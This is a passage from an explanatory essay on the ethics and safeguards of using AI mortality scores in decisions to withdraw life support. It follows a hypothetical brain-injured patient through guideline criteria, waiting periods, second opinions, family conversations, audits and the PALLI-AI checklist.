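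The best evidence for having doctors write down their own estimate first is indirect. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, the gain from combining doctors' estimates with the model's depended on the doctors having made their own, but the study didn't test whether writing an estimate first changes decisions. Independent judgements can also be wrong, as those doctors' pessimism showed. The exercise becomes a formality if a busy doctor enters 80% for every patient or has already heard the model's score from a colleague at the morning handover.

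A second opinion can protect a patient from one doctor's mistake. Nolan and colleagues cite a study of nine American hospitals in which the rate of withdrawing life support on neurological grounds within 72 hours of a cardiac arrest ranged from 20% to 60%. Hospitals with more neurological consultations had less early withdrawal. The consultations may have persuaded doctors to wait, but those hospitals probably differ in other ways too.

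A second doctor is a much weaker safeguard if he relies on the same information as the first. Suppose two doctors each wrongly give up on 10 of every 100 patients who could recover. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong about only one of those 100 patients on average. If a misleading score caused the errors, they could both be wrong about the same ten. The second doctor should therefore examine the patient before reading the score or his colleague's notes.

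Hospitals also need a rule for cases where two doctors disagree. Disagreement will be common, as it was among the specialists who reviewed cardiac arrest cases for Elmer and colleagues. Continuing treatment while the doctors resolve their disagreement is the safer default, unless the patient has refused that treatment.

### How long to wait

After a cardiac arrest, Nolan and colleagues recommend that doctors generally wait at least 72 hours before drawing conclusions about neurological recovery. Doctors must first rule out sedatives and other causes that could make the patient look worse than she is. If she is still unconscious, a poor outcome is likely when at least two of these signs are present:

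- neither the pupils nor the corneas respond to stimulation at 72 hours or later
- the brain's surface shows no response on either side to electrical stimulation of a nerve at the wrist
- the EEG shows severely suppressed activity more than 24 hours after the arrest
- the blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, is above 60 micrograms per litre at 48 or 72 hours
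- continuous, generalised muscle jerks last for 30 minutes or more within the first 72 hours
- a scan shows widespread damage from lack of oxygen

In one study, the two-sign rule produced no falsely pessimistic predictions, compared with 7% under the guidelines' older stepwise method. But the 95% confidence interval for the new rule ran from 0% to 8%, so the rule could still be wrong for about one in twelve of the patients who would recover. The German Society of Neurology's 2023 criteria require three signs, according to *A Critical Review on Misleading Evidence in Cardiac Arrest Trials*. Requiring a third sign should reduce false pessimism, but it leaves more families without a clear answer.

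If the signs are inconclusive, Nolan and colleagues advise doctors to keep observing and reassess the patient. Some of these patients wake late. In three studies, 22%, 29% and 34% of the patients counted were late awakeners, meaning they regained consciousness 48 hours or more after doctors stopped sedation. Between 73% and 90% of the late awakeners had a good neurological outcome. The last patients to wake in those studies did so on days 11, 12 and 23. Late awakening was more common with midazolam, a sedative that can linger in the body, than with propofol.

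Ruth's brain injury came from a fall, so doctors can't simply apply the cardiac arrest signs to her. Massad told Kusterbeck that American guidelines on bleeding in the brain advise waiting at least 48 hours before starting withdrawal. In 2015, the Neurocritical Care Society recommended a 72-hour observation period for devastating brain injuries in general. Half of the withdrawals in Alkhachroum's data on severe brain injuries came before either period was over. Some of those patients may have refused treatment in advance or had injuries that nobody could survive, but many doctors were evidently not waiting 72 hours.

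By day four, Ruth has already passed both minimum waiting periods. Waiting can become a formality if a doctor makes up her mind on the first day and then signs at hour 73. To avoid this, the team has to use the time to stop sedation, repeat the scan and talk to the family. Massad suggests a "prognostic pause" before any withdrawal, which would at least make doctors reconsider.

Exceptions can also make a rule ineffective. The protocol for STEPCARE, a large trial of care after cardiac arrest, says in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* that doctors should not withdraw life support before 72 hours on the basis of a poor neurological prognosis "only". That wording rightly allows earlier withdrawal when a patient has refused treatment or organs are failing, but a doctor could also add a second reason just to avoid the wait. It is uncertain how often hospitals follow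 such guidance. *Impact of the 2021 European Resuscitation Council-European Society of Intensive Care Medicine* (Lopes, Martins and colleagues, 2026), a study of the previous European guidelines, describes adherence as insufficiently evaluated.

In a time-limited trial, the family and doctors agree beforehand what they hope to see during the waiting period. Dong Chang and colleagues trained doctors at three Los Angeles hospitals to offer these trials and published the results in 2021. The median intensive care stay fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days, while about 58% of patients died in hospital both before and after the training. The unchanged death rate is reassuring, but this was a before-and-after study and didn't involve mortality scores. A trial is only a formality if the doctors have already decided to stop treatment on a set day whatever happens.

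### What the European guidelines say about AI

A mortality score isn't one of the six signs in the cardiac arrest guidelines, so doctors following them could not count a score of 85% as one of the two signs they need. Nolan and colleagues think software that interprets EEGs could make the results less subjective, but they want prospective studies at several hospitals to establish how well it predicts outcomes after cardiac arrest.

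They are more favourable towards automated pupillometers, which shine a standard light into the eye and measure the response. They suggest using one, if available, to confirm that the pupils don't react. Many of these devices also calculate a "neurological pupil index" with a proprietary algorithm. In three studies, the index value below which no prediction was falsely pessimistic ranged from 2.0 to 3.14, so even a measurement of one reflex has no agreed threshold.

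Two other chapters of the European guidelines discuss AI. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Ethics in Resuscitation* (2025) deals with transparency and the use of AI in resuscitation research, and *ERC Guidelines 2025 Systems Saving Lives* (2025) covers AI among other new technologies.

### What the family hears

If Ruth's husband doesn't know that a model was involved, he can't ask what information it used. The doctor could tell him: "Our software estimates that Ruth has an 85% risk of dying in hospital. It hasn't received her latest scan, and I don't rely on it alone." A line about AI in the admission papers would technically disclose the same thing, but he probably signed them while Ruth was in surgery.

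Ruth's husband also needs to understand how uncertain the figure is. In *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a proposed checklist for AI tools in palliative care, Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026) prefer a range, or a description of the best, worst and most likely outcomes, to a single number. Ruth's doctor might say that she will most likely die in hospital even with treatment, that at worst she will die within days, and that at best she will go home but need help every day. This tells her husband more about what might happen to her than 85% does. It can also mislead him if the doctor describes the best case so grimly that it sounds no better than the others.

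Stuart Finder, who directs the Center for Healthcare Ethics at Cedars-Sinai, told Kusterbeck that doctors should first describe the medical situation and then ask the family about the patient. He suggests asking how much treatment the patient would endure for a minimally acceptable outcome, and what chance of success she would find acceptable. If Ruth's husband answers the second question before he hears the score, it is less likely to influence his answer. Finder also advises against the phrase "withdraw care", because it can sound as if the staff no longer care about the patient.

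A family that still disagrees needs a way to challenge the decision before treatment stops. In 2015, five critical care societies, including the European one, recommended a process for such disputes that includes a second medical opinion, review by a hospital committee, an attempt to find another hospital and a chance to appeal outside the hospital. The committee should not include whoever set the score's threshold, because that person would be reviewing their own policy.

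An appeal route does not help a husband who agrees to withdraw life support because he has heard that his wife has no chance. A hospital could cover that case by automatically sending some decisions for review, such as those where the doctors disagree or record the score as their main reason. But reviewers who see only the score and the signed order are likely to approve almost everything.

### Two records of the same decision

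Suppose Ruth's family and doctors agreed on day four to try one more week of treatment. On day eleven she is still unconscious, and her score has risen to 92%. The table shows two entries a doctor might write when recommending withdrawal.

| | Entry that cites the score | Entry that gives reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reasons | "Predicted mortality 92%. Meets criteria." | "Unconscious for 11 days, the last 6 without sedation. MRI on day 9 shows damage to both sides of the upper brainstem. No improvement during the one-week trial." |
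| Part played by the score | Nothing recorded | "I estimated a 75% risk of death in hospital before opening the score. It is 92%, but the model has not received the MRI. I now estimate 80%. I would recommend the same without the score." |
| Uncertainty | Nothing recorded | "She might survive if we continued, probably with severe disability. Of our last 50 patients with scores of 90% or more, 6 left hospital alive, but we had stopped treatment for 30 of the others. If we stop now, we will never know whether I was wrong." |
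| Her values | "Family agrees." | "She nursed her sister after a stroke. Her husband and daughter each told me, separately, that she said she would refuse to live that way. I told them she has perhaps a one in five chance of surviving. They believe she would not take it." |
| Alternatives | Nothing recorded | "Two more weeks of treatment with a tracheostomy. Dr Pell examined her before reading my notes. He thinks she is more likely to survive than I do, but also expects severe disability." |
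| Person responsible | "E-signed 16:42" | "I recommend stopping the ventilator at noon tomorrow, and I am answerable for that. I will cancel the order if she follows a command or the family remember anything that changes our view of her wishes. Dr Helen Marsh" |

Ruth would probably die after either entry, but only the longer one gives reasons that other people can correct. Her daughter could say that the sister's case was different, and a nurse could point out that Ruth had a sedative on day eight. If Ruth had told her family that she would take any chance, the same reasoning would lead Dr Marsh to continue treatment, even with a predicted mortality of 92%.

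Dr Marsh admits to never knowing whether she was wrong. Mertens and colleagues ask doctors to admit this, and they want families to hear it too.

This record could also become a formality if doctors copy the wording from one patient to the next, or have a language model write plausible reasons from the notes. An auditor can catch some of this by comparing the sedation dates in the record with the drug chart, and by checking that the doctor saved her first estimate before she opened the score. It is harder to detect a doctor who based her decision on the score and found other reasons later.

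### Managers, audits and incident reports

A bed manager who can see individual scores may start asking doctors about particular patients. Hospitals can prevent this by giving bed and finance managers only totals, such as the number of beds likely to become free. In organ donation, hospitals already keep the transplant team out of the decision to withdraw life support, and Nolan and colleagues place donation after that decision. The separation fails if the manager phones the ward and asks which patients have scores above 80%.

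Audits can reveal patterns that no single record shows. Besides looking for a jump in withdrawals at the threshold, auditors can check whether doctors withdraw life support more often from one group of patients than from another with the same scores. Suppose they withdrew it from 18 of 30 patients who didn't speak the local language and 12 of 30 who did. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. If the percentages were the same but each group had 100 patients, it would arise about one time in 200. Small hospitals therefore need to pool several years of data or combine theirs with other hospitals' data. Auditors also have to check patients' recorded wishes, since one group may have refused treatment more often.

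A hospital that compares its doctors only with one another may miss a problem they all share. Alkhachroum suggests that hospitals ask whether their early withdrawal rate is unusually high, which requires figures from other hospitals. Even then, an audit can't identify the patients who would have recovered. Mertens and colleagues mention post-mortem examination as one possible way to confirm a prognosis, although examining a damaged brain would not always show what the patient could have regained.

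The hospital should also log when doctors disagree with the score, whether they think the patient's chances are better or worse than it predicts. These cases can reveal information that the model lacks, as they seem to have done at NYU Langone. Doctors should have to give a reason whether they accept or reject the score, because requiring one only for rejections would discourage disagreement. If the log shows no disagreements, it is more likely that doctors have stopped checking the score than that the model is perfect.

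If staff file incident reports only for unexpected outcomes, they will never report a death that the model predicted. The hospital has to define incidents by what people did, such as relying on a coma score taken under sedation, using the model outside its written purpose or telling a family that the computer gives the patient no chance. Staff should also report patients who survive despite a very high score. Reports become a formality if nobody tells the vendor about them, or if the only result is a reprimand for the doctor who signed.

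### The PALLI-AI checklist

Mora-Delgado and colleagues published PALLI-AI in September 2026. Each of its 22 items has one version for what researchers should report in a paper and another for what developers should build into the tool. Several items apply directly to Ruth's case. Under item 1, the tool's purpose should include the action that will follow from a prognosis, not just the prognosis itself. Item 15 covers how the tool keeps its prediction from causing the outcome through premature withdrawal of life support. Item 17 gives documented wishes and the surrogate priority over wishes that software has inferred. Item 18 covers authorisation, audit and override, and item 19 covers who is answerable and how the hospital monitors for signs of hastened death.

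Item 15 of the checklist applies whenever a decision that the prediction influences could produce the predicted outcome. Ruth's software meets that condition. The checklist's example of a safer design is an alert that only triggers a palliative care consultation and leaves treatment decisions to the team.

Mora-Delgado and colleagues tried the checklist on four published studies, including the Mayo Clinic trial. Of the 88 ratings, 10 were "reported", 32 "partly reported", 31 "not reported" and 15 "not applicable". None of the studies adequately reported a safeguard against self-fulfilling prophecy, and none reported who was answerable. The hospitals may still have had such safeguards, because hospitals often keep those details in internal files, where outsiders cannot check them.

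PALLI-AI is a good list of questions, but it provides only weak evidence that asking them helps patients. Three doctors from one national palliative care society wrote it, without patients, relatives, developers or regulators. They graded only 3 of the 22 items as supported by direct comparative evidence. They rated the four studies themselves, and they plan a formal consensus process and reliability tests. They say the checklist has no pass mark and nobody should use it to rank or exclude tools.

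Some items would also be easy to satisfy on paper. A vendor could answer item 15 by writing that clinicians make the final decision, which was true at the invented hospital where Ruth's doctor signed the draft order. Under item 18, actions should be reversible, but nobody can reverse a withdrawal once the patient has died. Dr Marsh's order can be reversed only until noon the next day, so a hospital that wants to meet item 18 in practice needs a delay between the order and the withdrawal.

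Mora-Delgado and colleagues cite the Liverpool Care Pathway, a British framework for looking after dying patients, as an example of the danger of box-ticking. Hospitals applied it as a mandatory protocol, which contributed to harm, and an independent review recommended replacing it with individual priorities of care.

### Statements by professional bodies

In a 2019 statement, the World Medical Association chose the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that such tools should support doctors' judgement and not replace it. Few doctors would object to that principle, but hospitals still have to work out how to tell support from replacement. Both of the doctors who could sign Ruth's order might sincerely say that the software had supported their judgement, even though one of them read only its output.

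The European cardiac arrest guidelines are more useful here, though they are mostly not about AI. In them, Nolan and colleagues tell doctors to separate the assessment of neurological prognosis from the discussion about withdrawal, in conversation and in the notes. They say withdrawal should also depend on age, other illnesses, the condition of other organs and the patient's preferences. Resuscitation Council UK gives the same advice. A hospital that followed it could not let software draft a withdrawal order from a mortality score, because that would join the two steps doctors are supposed to keep apart.

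The American Heart Association is more favourable towards fixed rules in a related decision, whether to withhold or stop CPR. Elmer and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics*, part of its resuscitation guidelines, write that set protocols for this decision can provide guidance, reduce bias and prevent moral distress. This is a fair argument against relying entirely on individual judgement. But a team doing CPR has minutes to decide, while Ruth's doctors have days to examine her and talk to her family. A protocol that requires the examination and the family conversation would protect her better than one that dictates the doctors' conclusion.

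### The case against more safeguards

Safeguards take time that staff could spend with patients. Suppose a hospital withdraws life support from 100 patients a year, and the extra examinations, records and meetings take three staff hours for each. That is 300 hours, less than a fifth of one full-time job. Waiting costs far more. Two extra days for each patient would use 200 bed-days, or $1 million at the $5,000 a day assumed earlier, and other patients may need those beds. The cost is easier to justify if the hospital reserves the full set of safeguards for decisions about life support, since an alert that only prompts a conversation doesn't need a second opinion and a three-day wait.

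A more serious objection is that waiting can keep patients alive in a condition they would have refused. Nolan and colleagues warn that overly cautious prognostication can leave patients severely disabled against their own and their families' wishes. Six months after cardiac arrest, 1 of 243 survivors in a northern European study was in a vegetative state, compared with 61 of 195 in an Italian study. Doctors in southern Europe withdraw life support less often, which probably explains part of the difference.

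A minimum observation period can also remove the option of dying by having life support withdrawn, because breathing often recovers before consciousness does. A patient who would have died without a ventilator in the first week may survive without one in the third. Some doctors call the earlier period a "window of opportunity for death". Nolan and colleagues note that this idea can create a sense of urgency and contribute to premature withdrawal. The fear of missing the window is still reasonable, so a patient's clear refusal of life support should override the observation period. Nolan and colleagues accept that withdrawal can be ethical even when the neurological prognosis is uncertain or favourable.

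A strict ban may discard predictions that would help. If Ruth's doctor put her risk of death at 95% and a reliable model put it at 60%, hiding the score could lead to her death. The doctor could still use the prediction if she saw it after recording her own judgement. The hospital could also treat a large gap between the two estimates, in either direction, as a reason to examine the patient again.
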